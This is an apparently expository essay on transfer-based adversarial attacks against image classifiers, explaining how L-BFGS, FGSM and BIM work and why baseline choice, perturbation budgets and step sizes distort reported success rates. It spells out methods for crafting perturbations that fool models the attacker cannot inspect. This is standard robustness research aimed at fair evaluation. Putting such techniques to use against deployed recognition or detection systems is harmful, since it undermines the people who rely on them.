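# FGSM, BIM and L-BFGS as Baselines for Transfer Attacks on Vision Models

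## Transfer attacks and the job of a baseline

A transfer attack fools an image classifier without access to its internals. The attacker slightly changes a photograph's pixels until a model on their own computer mislabels it, then submits the changed photograph to a different model, which often mislabels it too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred published attacks of this kind. Researchers usually support a new attack by showing that it fools a model it had no access to on a larger share of images than an older attack does. The older attack is the baseline. The L-BFGS attack (2013), the fast gradient sign method or FGSM (2014) and the basic iterative method or BIM (2016) are the oldest baselines in regular use.

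### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format each number is an integer from 0 to 255, and programs often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An image classifier takes all these numbers, x, and returns a probability for each class. On ImageNet, the photograph collection used for most of the results below, there are 1,000 classes. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the last layer is a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest number.

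The loss measures how badly that prediction fits the true label y. Attack papers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is about 4.6.

Training changes a model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. To choose the change, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y). It has one entry per pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly, so the attacker can raise the loss by brightening values with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. It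 requires the weights, so the attacker can run it only on a model whose internals they can access.

### Surrogates, victims and the attacker's goal

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every image they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that made the network mislabel it. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Some authors now reserve the term for images that fool a model, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, apply it to any image modified to fool a model, whether or not it succeeds. The second definition is better for comparing attacks, because a success rate is a share of all attempts, including the failures.

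An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Untargeted successes can be uninteresting. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that on ImageNet the model may only confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Targeted transfer is much harder. Kurakin and colleagues report a 2017 competition in which teams submitted attack programs to run against classifiers they had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 and the best targeted entry scored 0.40.

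Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting the attacker has everything, including the architecture and the weights. In one kind of black-box setting the attacker knows little but can send queries and watch the answers. The transfer setting removes the queries as well. The attacker crafts the image on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then applies it to the victim model in a single shot. (Some papers write "substitute" or "source" for the surrogate and "target" for the victim.)

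An attacker who makes no queries can still know a lot about the victim model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that nearly all recent papers assume the attacker has either the victim's training data or a model trained on the same dataset. Published transfer rates therefore mostly describe well-informed attackers, and an attacker who has to guess at the training data should probably expect lower rates.

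People measure transfer because an attacker often cannot inspect the deployed model. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers may return only a label or a few confidence scores. Sometimes the attacker cannot query the model at all. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the example of a malware author who must get past a victim's detection system without querying it first. In an early demonstration of transfer, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made adversarial images without access to the model inside a phone's image-recognition app, printed them, and pointed the phone at the prints. The app recognised the clean print as a washer and mislabelled the altered ones.

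Transfer tests also serve as a check on defences, but *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a model which resists one transfer attack may still not be robust in general, since the outcome depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the victim are. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. An attack's transfer rate is therefore specific to the surrogate, victim and set of images used.

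### The perturbation budget

With no limit on the change, an attacker could swap the photograph of a dog for a photograph of a cat and claim success. Papers therefore cap the size of the perturbation, x′ − x, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Two measures of size are common:

L∞ norm: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, which combines the changes to all pixel values. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm allowed. An L∞ budget of 16/255 lets every value in the image move up or down by as much as 16 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 6% of the full range. A red value of 100 could therefore end anywhere from 84 to 116.

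A change that is small under one norm can be large under the other. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Turning one of them from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1 under both norms, which is about sixteen times an L∞ budget of 16/255 but well within the L2 budget of 5 that Li and colleagues allow. Moving every value by 16/255 is a change of size 0.063 under L∞ and about 24 under L2. The success rate under one norm is therefore a poor guide to the rate under the other.

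The figure of 16 goes back at least to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who went no higher because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The 2017 competition drew its budgets from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels, and 16/255 became a common setting. Some later work is stricter. Li and colleagues use 8/255, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends 4/255 for untargeted tests, to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds mainly by visibly damaging the picture. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) doubled the budget to 32/255 for targeted tests because they are much harder.

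The L-BFGS attack uses the general-purpose optimiser of the same name to search for the smallest L2 perturbation that makes the surrogate return a chosen label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which uses the whole L∞ budget in one step, moving each pixel value up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. BIM, also called I-FGSM, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and keeps the image within the budget throughout.

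### The attack success rate

For an untargeted attack on N images, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

where f is the victim, x′ᵢ the i-th altered image and yᵢ its true label. The bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ, with tᵢ the label the attacker chose. If the victim mislabels 600 of 1,000 altered images, the untargeted rate is 60%.

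Taken literally, the untargeted formula also counts images that the victim would have mislabelled anyway. If a victim misclassifies 20% of unaltered images (its clean error), an attack that changes nothing has a 20% "success rate". Li and colleagues avoid this by drawing 5,000 images that all their victims classify correctly before the attack, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* keeps only images that every system under comparison gets right.

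### What the baseline measures

Suppose a paper reports a 60% success rate for its new attack. Some of that 60% comes from the new idea, and the rest comes from the similarity of the two models, the size of the budget, and the gradient steps that the attack shares with its predecessors. A baseline estimates the rest. The researcher runs a known attack that lacks the new idea, under the same conditions, and credits the idea with the difference between the two results.

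In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on a small network for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 200 units, and fed them to a similar network with layers of 100 units. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them. For comparison, they added random noise to the digits that was larger on average than the adversarial changes, and the second network's error was 0%. The direction of the adversarial changes must therefore matter, because their size cannot explain the 20.3% error.

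The same adversarial digits produced an even higher error, 23.8%, on a heavily regularised linear classifier, but very little of that error is due to transfer. The classifier misclassified 21.2% of its unaltered training digits, and random noise gave an error of 18.3%.

Random noise is a good enough baseline for testing the claim that adversarial directions transfer between models. It would be useless for testing a better way of using gradients, because any gradient attack should beat it. A baseline has to include everything in the proposed method except the idea being tested.

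The choice of baseline can greatly change how large an attack's improvement appears. Suppose a new attack fools the victim model on 60% of images, and its inventors report a gain of 40 points over a weak baseline that reaches 20%. If a stronger attack that was already public when they wrote reaches 57% on the same images and models, the new attack improves on it by only 3 points. The other 37 points were already achievable with the existing attack.

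Real figures can behave in much the same way. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum, meaning that each step also follows an accumulated average of earlier gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VGG-16 as the victim (both are standard image networks) and a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues measured these rates:

| Attack | Success rate on VGG-16 | Gain of MI-FGSM over it |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 36.5% | 21.4 points |
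| FGSM | 54.6% | 3.3 points |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | – |

BIM is the same attack without momentum, so the 21.4-point gain over BIM is a fair estimate of how much momentum helps an iterative attack on this pair of models. But someone who had been using plain FGSM would gain only 3.3 points by switching, and a paper that reported only the larger number would mislead that reader.

A difference in scores can also combine the effects of several ideas. The organisers of the 2017 competition supplied FGSM as an untargeted baseline, which scored 0.346. The winning entry used momentum, ran for ten steps, and attacked eight surrogates at once, and it scored 0.782. The gap of 0.436 measures how far the whole submission beat FGSM, which is all a competition needs, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of momentum.

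Suya and colleagues show that a published improvement disappeared when the baseline was strengthened. Their case concerns attacks that query the victim, scored by the average number of queries (fewer is better), but the same reasoning applies to transfer attacks. An attack called ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, had been reported as better than the Square Attack, a random search that uses none. In their rerun, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack 2,317. They then gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in a simple way, by trying a transfer attack first and running the Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100% against 97.7% for ODS-RGF. The advantage in the original comparison came from having surrogates at all, rather than from ODS-RGF's particular way of using them.

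Weak baselines do not seem rare in the transfer literature either. Wang and colleagues reran 27 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and found that several later ones fail to beat VMI-FGSM, an earlier refinement of MI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% across thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate, while two of its successors, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Both beat BIM, which averaged 27.7%.

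## The L-BFGS attack and the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how close a misclassified image can be to a correctly classified one, so their L-BFGS attack has no perturbation budget. It searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, whereas FGSM and BIM use a budget fixed in advance. Transfer scores for L-BFGS are therefore usually measured on much smaller perturbations than scores for FGSM, and comparing the two without accounting for this makes L-BFGS look weaker than it is.

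### How the attack works

Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a target label t. The attacker would like to solve

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where r is the perturbation, f(x + r) is the surrogate's label for the altered image and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps every altered value within the legal range. The first is awkward, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss term:

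minimise c·‖r‖ + J(x + r, t) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here J is the loss measured against the target label, so it is low when the surrogate gives t a high probability. The weight c controls how strongly the objective penalizes a larger perturbation. If c is very large, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged, and the label stays the same. If c is very small, the penalty is negligible and the image ends up deep inside the target class. An outer search tries different values of c, solves the problem again for each one, and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label to t. Carlini and Wagner, who write the same objective with the norm squared, suggest bisection for this search.

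Anyone implementing the attack should watch which way the search runs. Szegedy and colleagues write of finding the minimum c, but c multiplies the size term in their formula, so the smallest successful perturbation goes with the largest c that still changes the label. (Carlini and Wagner's own attack puts the weight on the loss term, and there the smallest successful c is the right one.)

L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) is the optimiser that solves the inner problem for each c. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits the algorithm to Liu and Nocedal (1989). Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of the objective. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which is how the slope changes from place to place, to set how far to move in each direction. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the full table of curvatures would have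 about 23 billion entries, so L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its last few steps, storing how the image and the gradient changed in each. It uses this history to compute a direction, then tries step lengths along it until the objective has fallen far enough. The attack uses a version that also keeps the pixel values in range.

The L-BFGS attack finds a small perturbation, but not provably the smallest. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner note that DeepFool, a later untargeted attack, finds adversarial examples closer to the original image than L-BFGS does.

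The attack is also slow because each value of c requires a full optimisation run with many gradient computations, whereas FGSM requires one gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that this slowness made it impractical at the time to train networks on adversarial examples.

Because the attack needs a target label, a researcher making an untargeted comparison can either pick one wrong label at random or run the attack towards many labels and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The second option gives smaller perturbations but takes longer. In their best-known example, Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label unrelated photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels on the 0–255 scale. An FGSM perturbation at 16/255 is roughly ten times as large.

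### The first transfer tables

The transfer experiments in the 2013 paper all use MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/784), which is the L2 norm divided by 28. They trained three linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay λ (a penalty on large weights), two networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. They crafted examples on each model until it got every digit wrong, then tested the other models on them. Each cell in the table gives the error rate of the model named at the top of its column.

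| Crafted on | Average distortion | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 0.01 | Linear, λ = 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
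| 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Unaltered training digits | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Many of the rates are well above the clean error in the last row, which was the first evidence that adversarial examples transfer. The table is much less useful for ranking surrogates, because the perturbations differ in size. The linear classifier with λ = 1 looks like the best surrogate, with 48.1% on the 100-100 network, but fooling it took perturbations more than twice as large as fooling the small networks did. Size doesn't explain every difference in the rates, though. Perturbations made on the 200-200 network were smaller than those made on the autoencoder, yet they fooled the 100-100 network more often (20.3% against 9.4%).

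The second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained network A (two hidden layers of 100 units) and network B (hidden layers of 123 and 456 units) on the first half, and network C (the same architecture as A) on the second. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The researchers crafted minimal perturbations of the test digits, measured their transfer, and then scaled each perturbation up to a distortion of 0.1.

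| Surrogate → victim | Training halves | Error at minimal size (about 0.06) | Error when stretched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | same | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | same | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | different | 5.9% | 43% |
| B → C | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → A | different | 8.2% | 27% |
| C → B | different | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Adversarial examples still transfer between models trained on entirely different data, but less well. The error also depends heavily on perturbation size, as the two columns show. At the minimal size, examples made on B raise A's error only about four points above the clean rate, which would make B look like a poor surrogate. Perturbations about two-thirds larger in the same direction fool A on almost every digit. These results come from small networks without convolutional layers on an easy task, so the exact rates are weak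 evidence about ImageNet.

### Why a minimal perturbation transfers badly

A model's decision boundary is the surface where its predicted label changes. The L-BFGS attack aims to stop just past the surrogate's boundary, and the victim's boundary is usually somewhere else. An example with two pixel values, a and b, shows how much this can matter. Let a positive score mean that the model is right:

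surrogate score = 2a + b − 2

victim score = a + 2b − 1.5

The image is (1, 1), which scores 1 on the surrogate and 1.5 on the victim. The smallest change that reaches the surrogate's boundary is (−0.4, −0.2), which has length 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 and points directly opposite the surrogate's gradient, (2, 1). An FGSM step of 0.6 lowers both of the image's values by 0.6, because both gradient entries are positive.

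| Change to (1, 1) | Largest coordinate | L2 length | Surrogate score | Victim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change: (−0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0.447 | 0 | 0.7 |
| FGSM step: (−0.6, −0.6) | 0.6 | 0.849 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Smallest change, rescaled to FGSM's L2 length: (−0.76, −0.38) | 0.76 | 0.849 | −0.90 | −0.02 |
| Smallest change, rescaled to FGSM's largest coordinate: (−0.6, −0.3) | 0.6 | 0.671 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

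The smallest perturbation brings the surrogate exactly to its decision boundary but leaves the victim correct with a margin of 0.7, while FGSM fools both models. Most of FGSM's apparent advantage in transfer comes from its larger step. Scaling the smallest perturbation to the length of the FGSM step lowers the victim's margin to about −0.02, which is enough to fool it, and shrinks the gap between the two attacks on the victim from 1.0 to about 0.28.

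However, the stretched change has a coordinate of 0.76, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.6. If the researcher scales it down to fit that budget, the victim is right again, at 0.3. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the older attack fools the victim in only one of them. The researcher has to choose the norm based on the claim being tested, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Later optimisation-based attacks

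Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of minimising a weighted sum of size and loss, and rebuilt most of the rest. Their main change was to the loss. A confident network's cross-entropy loss is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to get the search moving is then far too large later on, when the optimiser chases the loss and neglects the size of the perturbation. They used a margin between raw scores instead:

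g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score of class i, before the softmax. With κ = 0, this term stops falling as soon as the target class draws level with its strongest rival. They also replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size for each pixel value.

The loss seems to have mattered more than the optimiser. Carlini and Wagner found that the L-BFGS attack failed on networks trained by defensive distillation, a proposed defence that makes the raw scores very large. The attack failed because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero, and L-BFGS did not fail with the margin loss. If an L-BFGS baseline does badly on its own surrogate, the loss is the first thing to check.

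The parameter κ, called the confidence, matters most for transfer. At κ = 0 the attack usually lands close to the decision boundary, and higher values push the image further beyond it, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also explains. In the two-pixel example, if we treat the surrogate's score as the margin, κ = 0.9 gives almost exactly the stretched change that fooled the victim. Carlini and Wagner tested the effect on two MNIST models, each trained on half of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20. When the victim was a distilled network, reaching that rate took κ = 40. A higher κ generally needs a larger perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner did not hold the size constant, so these results do not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of size.

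An experiment on ImageNet comes closer to doing that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Their optimisation-based attack also uses Adam, and minimises

λ·d(x, x′) − log(1 − p(y | x′))

where d is the distance between the images and p(y | x′) is the probability of the true class. They found that they could set λ to 0, since Adam finds an adversarial example near the starting image anyway, and control the size of the perturbation through the learning rate. So this is no longer a search for the smallest perturbation. They compared it with FGSM and with the fast gradient method, which takes one step along the gradient itself instead of its signs. All three attacks used the same loss.

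Liu and colleagues give distortion as the root-mean-square change on the 0–255 scale and report the victim's remaining accuracy. Since every image started out correctly classified, subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the success rate. Averaging over the five surrogates, and over their twenty pairs of surrogate and victim, gives:

| Attack | Distortion | Success on the surrogate | Success on the other models |
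|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.125 | 1.2–1.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Adam, learning rate 4 | 22.5–23.8 | 100% | 80% |
| Fast gradient | 23.5–23.7 | 97% | 82% |
| FGSM | 23.1 | 93% | 74% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | – | 23% |

The first two rows are the same attack at two learning rates, and its transfer rate rises from 8% to 80%. The optimisation-based attack appears to transfer poorly if only its small version is compared with FGSM. At equal distortion, it is a few points ahead of FGSM and about level with the fast gradient method, though a two-point gap means little on 100 images. Matching on root-mean-square distortion also favours the fast gradient method over FGSM, whose sign step is the natural choice under an L∞ budget. These perturbations are large by present standards, because an L∞ budget of 16/255 limits the root-mean-square change to 16 levels.

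Liu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the 8%. For one image, they mapped the labels on a plane through pixel space and found a small hole, close to the original image, in the region that VGG-16 classifies correctly. A small perturbation can move the image into that hole and fool VGG-16, but the other networks have no hole there. The five networks' gradients were also nearly orthogonal, with average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. The cosine in the two-pixel example is 0.8, so real models are much less alike than it suggests.

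The optimisation-based attack had a clearer advantage when the surrogate was an ensemble. Liu and colleagues attacked four of the networks together and tested on the fifth, at a distortion of about 17. The optimisation-based attack fooled the fifth network on 94–100% of images, compared with 77–81% for the fast gradient method.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, targeted images made on a single surrogate rarely transferred. At a distortion of about 23, the optimisation-based attack always produced the chosen label on its surrogate, but at most 4% of its images received that label from another network. Raising the distortion to about 31 increased the rate for the best pair of networks to only 5%. Targeted fast gradient images had a success rate of 1% even on their own surrogate. A single step can only move an image along one line, and each network returned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels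 on the planes they examined, so the chosen label was usually absent. Optimising against four networks at once raised the targeted rate on the held-out network to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50), at a distortion of about 30. Beating the single-surrogate version of any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a new targeted attack transfers well.

### Including the attack in a fair comparison

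One way to include the L-BFGS attack is to match the distortion. For each image, the researcher scales the L-BFGS perturbation to the L2 norm of the competing attack's perturbation, clips the result to the legal pixel range, and measures the norm again, since clipping can reduce it. Matching each image is better than matching averages because minimal perturbations vary in size between images. Raising κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack serves the same purpose and lets the optimiser correct the perturbation's direction as it grows. In either case, the write-up should call the baseline a rescaled or high-confidence version, because it differs from the original 2013 attack.

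These attacks work with continuous pixel values, but a saved image holds whole numbers, so saving it rounds those values. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, but that it can't be ignored for much smaller changes. Rounding may push an image that is barely past the decision boundary back to the other side. They repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

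The other way is to plot success against distortion for every attack, which avoids having to justify a single budget. If one curve lies above the other throughout, that attack is better, and if they cross, the better attack depends on the budget. Liu and colleagues made such a plot for FGSM and the fast gradient method, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, by recording the smallest step along each direction that fooled both networks. They increased the step in small increments instead of using bisection because an attack that succeeds at one step size can fail at a larger one. For one image, ResNet-152 was wrong, then right, then wrong again as the perturbation grew, over four separate intervals. A curve of success at exactly a given size can therefore differ from a curve of success at any size up to it, and the caption should specify which is plotted.

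Under the usual L∞ budget, BIM already provides a many-step attack that respects the limit, so a rescaled L-BFGS perturbation adds little. That probably explains why the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't list L-BFGS among its 27 gradient-based attacks, which include FGSM and BIM, or among its 19 input-transformation attacks or the 17 that change the loss. One benchmark can't show how common the omission is, and L-BFGS does appear elsewhere, for instance in a study of commercial vision services. It is most useful as a baseline for a new method that claims to transfer with unusually small L2 perturbations, because the size of the perturbation is part of the claim.

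## FGSM and BIM: one step and many steps

Under the same L∞ budget, FGSM usually changes an image more in total than BIM does, because BIM recomputes the gradient after each small step and its steps can partly cancel.

### Why FGSM takes the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear model, whose score is Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. Under an L∞ budget each rᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The best choice is rᵢ = ε where the weight is positive and rᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The score then rises by

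ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = εmn

where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. The rise grows with n, although no single value moves by more than ε. A 224 by 224 colour image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so with weights of the same average size, the same budget moves the score 192 times as far.

A network's loss is not linear, but close to the original image a linear function approximates it:

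J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The attacker can't change J(x, y), so only the sum matters, and the same argument applies with the gradient in place of the weights. The result is FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function returns 1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for zero. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss against the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

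Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This is the right choice under an L∞ budget because moving one value doesn't limit how far the others can move. In the earlier two-pixel example, the surrogate's gradient is (2, 1) and the budget is 0.6. The FGSM step lowers the surrogate's score by 1.8, while a step along the gradient, scaled to the same limit, is (−0.6, −0.3) and lowers it by 1.5. Under an L2 budget, moving one value leaves less for the others, and the best step follows the gradient. This is the fast gradient method, which Liu and colleagues compared with FGSM.

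The derivation is exact for logistic regression, because the loss depends only on a linear score and always rises as that score gets worse. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The derivation is only approximate for deep networks, but FGSM still worked on them, producing 89.4% error on one MNIST network at the same budget. Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly.

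That inference looks too strong. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its FGSM version share a region and found that they do not. The networks were also less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. So FGSM can work without the loss being linear over the whole step, but its derivation doesn't guarantee that a full step of 16/255 is a good one.

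### BIM recomputes the gradient

Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM in their 2016 paper on printed photographs. It starts from the unaltered image and repeats one update:

x′₀ = x

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)) )

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every value by the step size α, and clips any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. On the 0–255 scale, the range for value i runs from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(255, xᵢ + ε). With a budget of ε = 16, a value that started at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255. The range always comes from the original image x, because clipping around the previous step's image would let the perturbation grow past the budget.

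Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so each pixel value moved by one brightness level per step, and they ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That gives 5 steps for a budget of 4, 10 for a budget of 8, 20 for 16 and 36 for 32. They chose this rule heuristically so that the image could reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. At a budget of 16, the rule allows four more steps than a value needs to reach the edge, so a value that takes its first two steps in the wrong direction can still get there.

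Recomputing the gradient makes a large difference on the surrogate. On a ResNet-50 surrogate with a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 49.2% for FGSM and 99.6% for BIM. FGSM did better on VGG-16, as the earlier table showed. BIM's advantage on the surrogate also depends on the budget. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with both methods on 50,000 images. BIM produced better adversarial images at budgets below 48 but did not improve with larger ones. FGSM pushed accuracy close to zero at a budget of 128, where the perturbation essentially destroys the picture.

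### How far each value moves

A common setting today is a budget ε of 16 with ten steps of 1.6. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used ten steps and set the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Wang and colleagues use the same values. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16, so no pixel value can change by more than the budget, and clipping only has to keep it between 0 and 255.

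With this setting, how far a value moves depends on how often its gradient entry changes sign. If the sign never changes, the value moves 16 levels. One step in the opposite direction cancels one of the other nine, so the value moves 12.8 levels. Each further opposite step reduces the distance by another 3.2, and a value whose gradient sign alternates ends where it began. The table compares this setting with others, ignoring the limits at 0 and 255.

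| Attack | Sign never changes | One contrary step | Sign alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 16 | 16 | – | – |
| BIM, budget 16, 10 steps of 1.6 | 16 | 12.8 | 0 |
| BIM, budget 16, 20 steps of 1 | 16 | 16, or 15 if it comes last | 0 |
| BIM, budget 8, 100 steps of 1 | 8 | 8, or 7 if it comes last | 0 |

The gradient's sign can easily alternate from step to step. Suppose the surrogate's loss is highest when one pixel value is 5 levels above its original. Steps of 1.6 take the value to 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4, which is past the peak, and it then alternates between 4.8 and 6.4. A step proportional to the gradient would shrink as the loss flattened out, but a sign step is always the same size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) points out that sign steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

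FGSM takes only one step, so no later step can cancel it. It moves every value by 16 levels unless the gradient entry is exactly zero or the value reaches 0 or 255 first. Its L2 norm is therefore close to the most the budget allows (about 24 for a 224 by 224 colour image, as calculated earlier). BIM's norm is smaller whenever gradient signs change between steps. Suppose half of the values never change sign, a quarter take one step in the opposite direction and a quarter alternate. The root-mean-square change is then 13.0 levels, compared with 16 for FGSM. If every sign were a coin flip, it would be about 5.1. Both attacks would still have an L∞ size of 16 as long as at least one value had moved the full 16 levels.

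Larger perturbations tend to transfer better, so the difference in perturbation size between the two attacks may account for part of FGSM's lead over BIM on VGG-16.

Li and colleagues instead use 100 steps of size 1 and a budget of 8. A pixel value whose gradient sign never changes reaches the edge of the budget after eight steps, and clipping cancels the other 92. A value can cross from one edge to the other in 16 steps, so there is ample time to recover from early mistakes. If its first two steps go the wrong way, it still ends at 8. In the ten-step setting, the same two mistakes leave it at 9.6 out of 16 because there are no spare steps. The BIM baselines in these two benchmarks would therefore be different attacks in practice even if their budgets were the same.

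Step size can also vary within a single paper. Dong and colleagues use α = ε/T for their main results, but when they vary the budget from 1 to 40, they fix α at 1 and increase the number of steps with the budget. Using ten steps at every budget would therefore not reproduce that experiment.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted how many values reach the edge of the budget under PGD, a close relative of BIM. They used a budget of 8/255 against a network trained to resist such attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After one step 31.7% of the values were at the edge, after three steps 74.5%, and after seven steps 86.9%. They had tuned the step size, and even at the smallest size they tried, seven steps added up to 1.4 times the budget. The steps of BIM with α = ε/T add up to exactly the budget, so I expect fewer of its values to reach the edge.

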